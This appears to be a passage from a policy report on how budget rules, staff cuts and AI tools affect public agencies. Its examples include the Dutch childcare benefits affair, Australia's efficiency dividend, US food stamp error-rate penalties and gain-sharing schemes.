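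Staff cuts at a tax authority can also reduce revenue. *Waarom bezuinigingen op ambtenaren veel geld kosten* (Kram and Box, 2026) argues that such cuts end up costing money, using the US tax agency's audits of companies as its main example. The Dutch authority already fails to collect some of the tax it is owed because it is short of staff, according to Joop. AI could help if it found more unpaid tax, but the authority would then need to keep the inspectors to pursue it.

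### What unchecked errors cost Dutch families

The same authority was responsible for the childcare benefits affair, in which it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters for more than a decade and demanded that they repay their childcare allowances. It used software to score applications for risk, and the Dutch data protection regulator found that its use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

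The authority's rules then turned small errors into large debts, because until 2019 it applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole €10,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority often refused them a payment plan because it had labelled them as fraudulent or negligent. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages.

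As in Michigan and Australia, much of the harm came from the rule itself, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Parents also struggled to learn what they had done wrong, and their objections went unanswered for months or years. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

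The state promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent. Compensation has cost billions of euros, which could cancel out several years of savings from a leaner tax authority. It has also taken a great deal of staff time, and Van der Meer listed the affair among the areas where the government can hardly spare people now.

Two of Van der Burg's other proposals would make a similar failure harder to spot. He wants fewer evaluations of laws. He also wants tighter rules on freedom of information requests, because he says many are too broad to answer. Parents, journalists and MPs spent years trying to get documents about the childcare debts, and those documents helped to expose what the authority had done.

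### France's assistant for every public employee

France has taken a different approach. In June 2026 its government said it was giving all public sector workers a conversational AI assistant, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). It also said it would not accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises their dealings with the public.

In a ten-month trial before the rollout, the assistant cut the time spent on writing tasks by about 12% and on summarising documents by about 16%. Someone who spends a quarter of the week writing and a tenth of it summarising would save about 4.6% of their working time, or a little under two hours in a 40-hour week. The Dutch review expects about the same gain over ten years.

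An employee would need to spend the entire week summarising documents to save the 15.6% that the Dutch plan requires. But the trial tested an assistant that helps with individual tasks, and AI that handles whole cases could save much more. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours faster adoption, estimated in 2024 that AI could save a fifth of public employees' time. Critics objected that the institute had used AI to do the analysis. Neither figure reflects the accuracy of the finished work.

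France's promise protects jobs from AI but leaves open how the hours saved will be used. Unless those hours produce more output or better service, the public would pay for the assistant and get nothing back. With the promise in place, the government is not counting on savings that have yet to appear, and staff should be more willing to report the time they save. But if AI improves enough to do much of the work itself, the government will have to choose between keeping its promise and lowering its costs.

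### Complaints and claims written with AI

AI can also add to the government's work, because the public uses it too. In August 2026 Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School and co-authors published a study of what they call "agentic flooding", a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests to government as AI makes them easier to produce. They documented 84 cases in 11 countries. Despite the name, most involved people using ordinary chatbots to draft polished, legal-sounding text, not AI agents acting by themselves.

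A complaint that once took an evening to write now takes a few minutes with AI, but an official still has to read it, check the facts and give a lawful answer. A long letter full of legal arguments may take more time to answer than a short one. If AI cut the time staff spend on each case by 16%, as it did for summarising in France, a 19% rise in cases would use up the whole saving.

The effect would be larger in an agency that had already lost staff. With 20% fewer people and the same number of claims, each remaining employee would have 25% more work. If claims also rose by 20%, the increase would be 50%. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, expects AI to both increase and reduce staffing, and doubts that the cabinet will meet its targets. She points out that the government has hired more people after earlier cuts.

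The study shows that such surges happen, but a collection of 84 cases cannot show how common they are or how many extra staff they require. Governments can also use AI to sort requests, find duplicates and draft replies, which would offset some of the extra work, mostly in simple cases. Officials may still want a person to decide on a benefit or a penalty, and courts will want a judge to decide cases.

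Some of the additional claims come from people who had a good case but could not write a convincing letter or afford a lawyer. A chatbot might also help applicants like those who gave up when US Social Security offices closed. Schmitz et al. warn that the quickest remedies, such as charging a fee, risk shutting out people with genuine claims. A fee of €50 would hardly deter a company that files hundreds of speculative claims hoping to win a few large ones, but it could stop a parent who is already in debt from contesting a wrong decision.

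## Budget and employment rules that decide who keeps a saving

The Dutch cabinet had to announce its cuts and defend them in parliament. Some other governments cut agency budgets automatically each year, or tie an agency's income to how long its work takes. Rules like these often determine what happens to saved time before a manager can choose.

### Australia's efficiency dividend

Australia introduced its efficiency dividend, an automatic yearly cut to an agency's running-cost budget, in the 1987-88 budget. The cut is made on the assumption that productivity rises. The first rate was 1.25%. According to a committee report from the Parliament of Australia, the government wanted to give managers more responsibility for using staff and money efficiently. The rate has usually been 1% or 1.25%, with a peak of 4% in 2012-13, according to Hamilton's *Public sector staffing, organisation and efficiencies*.

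Annual cuts of 1% compound, so an office that started with A$100m would have A$90.4m after ten years, before any allowance for inflation or new duties. The table shows an office that spends its whole budget on staff and starts with just enough capacity (100) for its work. In the last two columns, the office gets a tool in year three that permanently raises output per hour.

| Year | Capacity with no useful tool | With a 5% gain from year 3 | With a 20% gain from year 3 |
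|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 101.9 | 116.4 |
| 5 | 95.1 | 99.9 | 114.1 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 95.0 | 108.5 |

The treasury takes the same amount in all three cases. With no tool, each remaining employee has to do almost 11% more work by year ten to keep the service going. A 5% productivity gain makes up for about five years of cuts, and a 20% gain leaves the office with spare capacity even after ten years.

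Large tools can take many years to pay for themselves. In Britain, HMRC plans to invest £605m in its digital services over four years and to save £678m over ten, according to *10 Year Efficiency Projections*. The projected savings are only £11m in the first year, and HMRC would not recover the whole investment until 2035-36. An agency facing a yearly cut would have to find other savings while it waited.

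Australian agencies receive indexation, a yearly increase that covers part of the rise in wages and prices, so their budgets may still grow in cash terms. The efficiency dividend reduces that growth. In 2013 David Tune, then head of the Department of Finance, told a Senate hearing that the government assumed 55% of the dividend's savings would come from staff costs. On that assumption, a 1% cut to a A$100m budget would take A$550,000 from staffing, or about five posts at A$110,000 each.

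The Department of Finance's *Exemptions from the annual ongoing efficiency dividend* lists the public broadcasters and the intelligence agencies as fully exempt from the cut in 2025-26, along with about 89% of the Department of Defence's funding. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits and answers claimants' calls, is not on the list, so the dividend applies to the kind of office where staff shortages most directly affect vulnerable users.

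Small agencies have long complained that the dividend hurts them more because they have fewer ways to economise. A parliamentary committee examined the complaint in 2008, defining small agencies as those with running costs below A$150m a year. According to the Parliament of Australia, finance officials replied that only agencies with about 20 staff could make that argument. The Australian Public Service Commission told the committee that productivity is never "totally exhausted". The committee decided to keep some form of top-down pressure because agencies had found efficiencies over time and would probably find more.

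The rate is also less predictable than an automatic rule suggests. *Dealing with the inflated dividend*, published in The Canberra Times while Scott Morrison was prime minister, noted that the rate had not been at its standard 1% for 14 years. By late 2025 it was back to 1%, but the government then asked agencies to identify further savings of up to 5% (Johnson 2025, *APS bosses told to find big savings*). Ministers said they wanted to redirect money from low-priority work and were not asking for staff cuts, but several agencies were already planning layoffs.

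### Norway and Sweden

Norway's version began in 2015. The government assumed that public productivity would grow by 0.5% a year and took that share of every agency's running costs for its own priorities. Parliament raised the cut to between 0.6% and 0.8% in each of the first four years. The cuts totalled about 3.3% over the first five years.

For *ACPD as an efficiency tool* (2019), Oppegaard, Seip and Svalund surveyed managers and employee representatives about how agencies had coped. Over 70% said their agency left posts empty when people retired or resigned, and three quarters said the reform had increased workloads. Among those whose agencies had made cuts, more than 60% reported worse service and 43% reported measures to improve efficiency. A trade union group commissioned the study and only 30% of those invited replied, so unhappy staff may be over-represented.

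The researchers' interviews suggest that the effects worsen with time. At first, agencies could protect their main work by cutting travel, support services and vacant posts, but later some had to reduce services to the public. Employee representatives also complained that budgets were often cut to capture gains from digital tools before the tools had made anyone more efficient. According to a document published by the Stortinget, Norway's parliament, the finance ministry could not have checked this centrally because it had no overall record of what agencies did to save money.

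Sweden cuts agency budgets through the yearly adjustment for rising costs. The finance ministry raises the wage part of each budget in line with white-collar labour costs in manufacturing, then subtracts average productivity growth in private services. For 2020, labour costs had grown by 2.87% and the deduction was 1.27%, so the wage part rose by 1.60%. An agency with SEK 64m in wage costs got about SEK 1m more instead of SEK 1.8m. If it gave its staff the same pay rises as industry, it had to cover the other SEK 0.8m itself.

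From 2011 to 2020 the deduction came to about SEK 1bn a year, or 0.6% of agencies' budgets, according to *Räkna med mindre* (2022), an audit by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen. Over the decade it reduced agencies' purchasing power by 7%, but politicians also gave agencies new money, often for new tasks, which added 19%. The 162 budget lines in the sample therefore grew by 12% in real terms, although about a third of them shrank. The deduction moved money from agencies' existing work to the government's new priorities, much as Norway's cut did.

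Riksrevisionen concluded that the deduction had not prevented agencies from doing their jobs. That judgement rests mainly on interviews and documents, because the auditors had hoped to measure productivity at three agencies but could not. The union Fackförbundet ST is much more critical. In *Statsförvaltningen är urholkad* (2022), it claims that the deduction reduced agencies' 2021 funding by SEK 62bn. That would be about 30% of the budgets the auditors studied, so the union is presumably adding up deductions since the 1990s. The figure also does not seem to allow for the money that politicians put back.

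Denmark has generally cut budgets by 2% a year since 1993, which would compound to 18% over ten years. New Zealand's usual rule gives departments no increase for inflation, so price rises of 2% a year would reduce their spending power by about as much. The New Zealand Government is also counting on NZ$2bn from future budget reductions, which agencies are supposed to achieve through higher productivity (*Public service transformation*, 2026).

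### Limits on headcount

A government can also limit an agency's staff numbers instead of its budget. If an agency may employ no more than 100 people but has work for 110, it can comply by hiring ten contractors at twice the cost of employees. The work then costs more than it would with ten more employees, even though the agency looks more efficient by its official staff count.

Australia had a staffing cap of this kind. Between 2012-13 and 2021-22, staff numbers fell by 4.5% while departments' spending rose by 35.2% in cash terms, according to the Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 4*. In 2021-22, 112 agencies paid A$20.8bn for outsourced work equivalent to 53,900 full-time staff. The work had clearly not disappeared along with the posts, although the government that published these figures was criticising its predecessor's policy, and some of the extra spending reflects inflation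 and new programmes.

### Funding by minutes per claim

American states run unemployment insurance, and the federal government pays most of the administrative costs. The US Department of Labor divides the money partly by multiplying each state's expected workload by the minutes its staff take per task. A state that handles claims faster can therefore receive a smaller grant.

Suppose a state expects 100,000 new claims and spends 30 minutes on each. That is 50,000 hours of work, or about 31 full-time posts at 1,600 hours a year. At $90,000 a post, the grant for this task would be $2.8m. If new software cuts the time to 20 minutes, the same formula gives 21 posts and a grant of $1.9m.

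The state could cut ten posts and save about $900,000 in pay, but it would benefit only until the department updates its figure for minutes per claim. It would then lose about the same amount in grant and still have to pay for the software. Because Congress sets the national total, much of the lost grant would probably go to other states. A state that instead spends the ten saved minutes checking claims would still take 30 minutes per claim and keep its grant.

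The grant also falls when fewer people claim, as Michigan's did before its 2012 layoffs.

### Payment per patient

A hospital that earns a fee for each patient has an incentive to use saved time to treat more patients. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a shift at £150 each, and software that writes the notes lets the doctor see 13.4% more, as in the London study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital. The hospital earns about £400 more per shift and can keep what is left after paying for the software and the extra patients' tests and nursing.

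Under a fixed budget, a hospital receives no extra income for treating the same 2.7 patients, who still need tests. England has paid hospitals per patient for much of their planned treatment but has funded emergency care largely through fixed sums. The emergency departments where AI notes saved the most time therefore had little financial reason to treat more people, though the patients already waiting may have been reason enough.

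American outpatient clinics usually earn a fee for each visit, but the gains there look smaller. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one AI note-taking tool cut note-writing time by about a tenth, and another made no clear difference. At the University of California, San Francisco, doctors who adopted such tools saw just under one extra patient a week and billed for somewhat more work. This comparison was not randomised, so some of the increase may be because keen or busy doctors were more likely to adopt the tools.

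Clinics book appointments in fixed slots, so a doctor who saves a few minutes on each note cannot fit in another patient unless the schedule changes. The doctor is more likely to finish the day's paperwork earlier. This helps doctors who used to write notes at home in the evening, but it does not shorten the waiting list.

Hospitals can also gain without treating more patients. A longer note may record enough detail to justify a higher charge. If four of a doctor's 20 daily visits moved from a $90 rate to a $130 rate, the clinic would earn $160 more a day. Some of the higher charges would be correct, because hurried doctors leave things out of their notes. Either way, the insurer or the government would pay more and get no share of the time saving.

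### The new cost of food stamp errors

Until recently, American states paid about half the cost of running food stamps and none of the cost of the benefits. Under a law President Trump signed in July 2025, states have had to pay 75% of administrative costs since October 2026. From October 2027 a state will also pay part of the benefits unless its payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, is below 6%. The table shows the cost to a state whose residents receive $1bn a year in benefits.

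| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $50m |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $100m |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150m |

Small changes in accuracy can therefore save a state a lot of money. A state with $81m of wrong payments and an error rate of 8.1% would save $50m a year by correcting $2m of them, which would lower its rate to 7.9%. The national rate was 10.9% in fiscal 2024, so most states had reason to worry about their error rates.

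The change to administrative costs pushes states to employ fewer people. The state used to pay $40,000 towards an $80,000 caseworker and now pays $60,000. But caseworkers also prevent errors. If 100 more of them cut the error rate from 8.1% to 7.9%, the state would spend $6m to save $50m. A state that understood this would hire them, but its budget office has to find the $6m immediately and may not see the $50m for years. From fiscal 2029 the state's share of benefit costs depends on its error rate three years earlier, so this year's accuracy will determine its share in fiscal 2030.

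Software can reduce errors more quickly, for example by comparing the income a family reports with payroll records. Britain's experience with carers and Child Benefit suggests this works if staff check the matches before anybody loses money. States that buy the software to save on staff may skip that check.

Refusing more people can also lower the error rate. Suppose the state in the example demands more documents from families with irregular earnings, whose benefits are the hardest to calculate. Families receiving $100m a year drop out, and $15m of that was overpaid. The state's wrong payments fall from $81m to $66m out of a new total of $900m, an error rate of 7.3%. Its own bill for benefits falls from $100m to $45m. The families lose $85m a year that they were entitled to.

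Federal reviewers check a sample of refusals and closed cases, but they report the results as a separate error rate that does not affect the share of benefits the state pays for. The state would therefore pay nothing extra when families lose benefits over missing paperwork, as many did in Indiana.

States might also lower their reported error rates without making fewer errors, because their own staff do the first review of the sampled cases. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7m to settle federal allegations that they had biased their error rates. Those rates determined bonuses and penalties at the time, and the sums at stake are far larger now.

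The law also lets states with error rates above about 13.3% put off paying for benefits by up to two years. Congress gave them time to improve, but a more accurate state, with a 13% error rate, has to pay from the start.

### Job protections

Under federal law, only public employees hired under merit rules can decide who is eligible for food stamps. The state has to choose these employees on ability and cannot dismiss them for political reasons. If an application takes 30 minutes of staff time, including 12 for the interview and the decision, software or a contractor can take over at most the other 18, or 60%.

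Indiana's state employees kept the final decision too, but that did not help applicants whose documents the call centres had lost. An official who receives an incomplete file will refuse the claim, which is the correct decision based on that file. The rule would protect applicants better if it also gave officials time to find out what was missing and required them to do so.

New York protects employees more directly. A law signed in December 2024 bars state agencies from using AI in ways that lead to employees being dismissed or displaced or having their hours cut. Agencies also may not transfer employees' existing duties to an AI system or use one to override a union agreement.

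If a New York office of 100 people adopts a tool that saves 15% of their time, it cannot dismiss 15 of them. It has to use the time for something else, such as shorter waits or more thorough checks. It also cannot count the 15 salaries as a saving when it decides whether to buy the tool, so some worthwhile tools may look too expensive, particularly in offices without a backlog.

Protecting employees does not always protect their posts. If 5% of the office's staff leave each year, it could shrink by 15 posts in a little over three years without dismissing anybody. The ban on transferring duties may stop New York's agencies from letting software take over a vacant post, but a breach would be hard to prove. In Norway, leaving posts empty was the most common response to the yearly cut. A 1% dividend is well below normal staff turnover, so an agency could make all its cuts by not replacing people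 who leave, without breaking a promise on redundancies.

Unions can negotiate protections where the law provides none. In Ontario, two public sector unions, OPSEU and CUPE, are bringing AI clauses to contract talks, but a recent arbitration ruling shows that employers are resisting, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). A useful clause would cover more than dismissals, for example by requiring the employer to consult staff before buying a tool, retrain those whose work changes and set aside time to check the tool's output. Time for checking would help service users as well as staff.

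### The ratchet effect

Job protections remove one reason for staff to hide the time they save, but their managers may have another. The economist Martin Weitzman described the problem in a 1980 paper on what planners called the ratchet principle. When a manager earns a bonus for beating a target, the planner raises the next target. A sensible manager will therefore hold back, because good results now make later targets harder to meet.

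A public office can lose most of a saving if the treasury keeps cutting its budget in response. Suppose an office could introduce software that permanently saves £100,000 a year, and could spend whatever it keeps on improving its service. After each year, the treasury would cut the office's budget by 30% of the remaining saving. The office would keep £100,000 in the first year, £70,000 in the second, £49,000 in the third and about £4,000 in the tenth.

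Later money is worth less to the office, so it has to discount these sums before comparing them with the cost of the project. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the permanent saving is worth £1.1m today, but the office's share of it is worth only £275,000. If the change would cost the office £400,000 in money and disruption, it would benefit the public but leave the office worse off. A manager in that position might drop the project, or adopt the software quietly and let staff work at an easier pace.

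In Weitzman's model, the manager's incentive shrinks when the planner takes more of each gain or when the manager cares more about the future. A manager who plans to stay for ten years loses more from a higher target than one who will leave next year.

The grants for unemployment offices work like this, because a state reveals its own gains when it reports fewer minutes per claim. The efficiency dividend largely avoids the problem. An Australian agency that becomes 3% more efficient loses the same 1% as one that makes no gain, and keeps the difference. Sweden bases its deduction on productivity in private services, so an agency cannot raise its own deduction by working faster.

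In the 1980s Denmark based each agency's cut on studies of its productivity, but critics doubted that the studies were reliable. In 1993 the government changed to a flat 2% cut, according to Riksrevisionen. A flat rate is unfair to agencies that have little left to save, but it does not penalise agencies for improving. Britain has moved in the opposite direction, and its departments now agree individual targets based on their own plans, with an expected minimum of 1% a year, according to the Office for Value for Money's *The OVfM report* (2025). A department that finds more to save may get a higher target next time.

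A flat cut avoids the ratchet only if the government sticks to it. When Australia asked agencies to identify up to 5% of their budgets as low priority, those with spare money had a good reason not to report it.

It is hard to tell how often offices hide gains, because gains that are successfully hidden leave no record. South Korean workers who saved time with AI mostly did not produce more. That is consistent with hiding, but they may have had no more work to do.

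### Letting offices keep part of a saving

Under gain-sharing, an agency keeps an agreed part of what it saves. In the example of the £400,000 project, the treasury could promise the office half of the saving permanently. The office's share would then be worth £550,000, and the project would be worthwhile for both sides. The treasury could also let the office keep the full £100,000 a year for five years, which is worth about £417,000, and take all of it from then on.

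Sweden lets agencies carry unspent money into the next year, up to 3% of their budget, so an agency with SEK 100m can keep SEK 3m. This reduces the pressure to spend everything by December. The carryover is too small to pay for a large project, and it does not protect the agency from a lower budget in later years.

The same idea could work for unemployment offices. If the US Department of Labor fixed each state's minutes per claim for five years, a state that cut its time from 30 minutes to 20 would keep about $900,000 a year in the earlier example. It could spend the money on the software and on staff to check the software's work. States that are already fast would gain less than slow ones, which some people would call unfair.

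Gain-sharing depends on agreeing how much an office has saved. An office can overstate its savings by claiming that its costs would otherwise have risen, and HM Treasury already has to separate real efficiencies from spending that did not happen. The simplest check is to set the baseline before the project starts, using the recorded cost per case. This fails if cases become harder, as HMRC's calls did.

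An office might also save money by doing worse work. Gain-sharing makes this problem worse if the office keeps half of what it saves by removing its checkers. The agreement needs a condition on errors that covers wrongful refusals, overpayments and the time people wait for a correction. Michigan's penalty fund is an example of what can happen without one, because the state could spend money it had taken from people it had wrongly accused.

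Congress could add the same protection to the food stamp law by counting wrongful refusals in the error rate that sets each state's share of benefit costs. It could also replace the steps at 6%, 8% and 10% with a gradual scale, so that a state would gain a little from each improvement and states near a threshold would have less reason to refuse doubtful cases. Reviewers would need to examine many more refusals, since chance variation in a small sample could change a state's bill substantially.

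Agencies also have to believe that the government will keep its side of the agreement. A five-year agreement can outlast the ministers who signed it, and their successors may need the money. Several Australian governments have raised the efficiency dividend above its standard rate, so agencies there would have good reason to ask for the agreement to be written into law.
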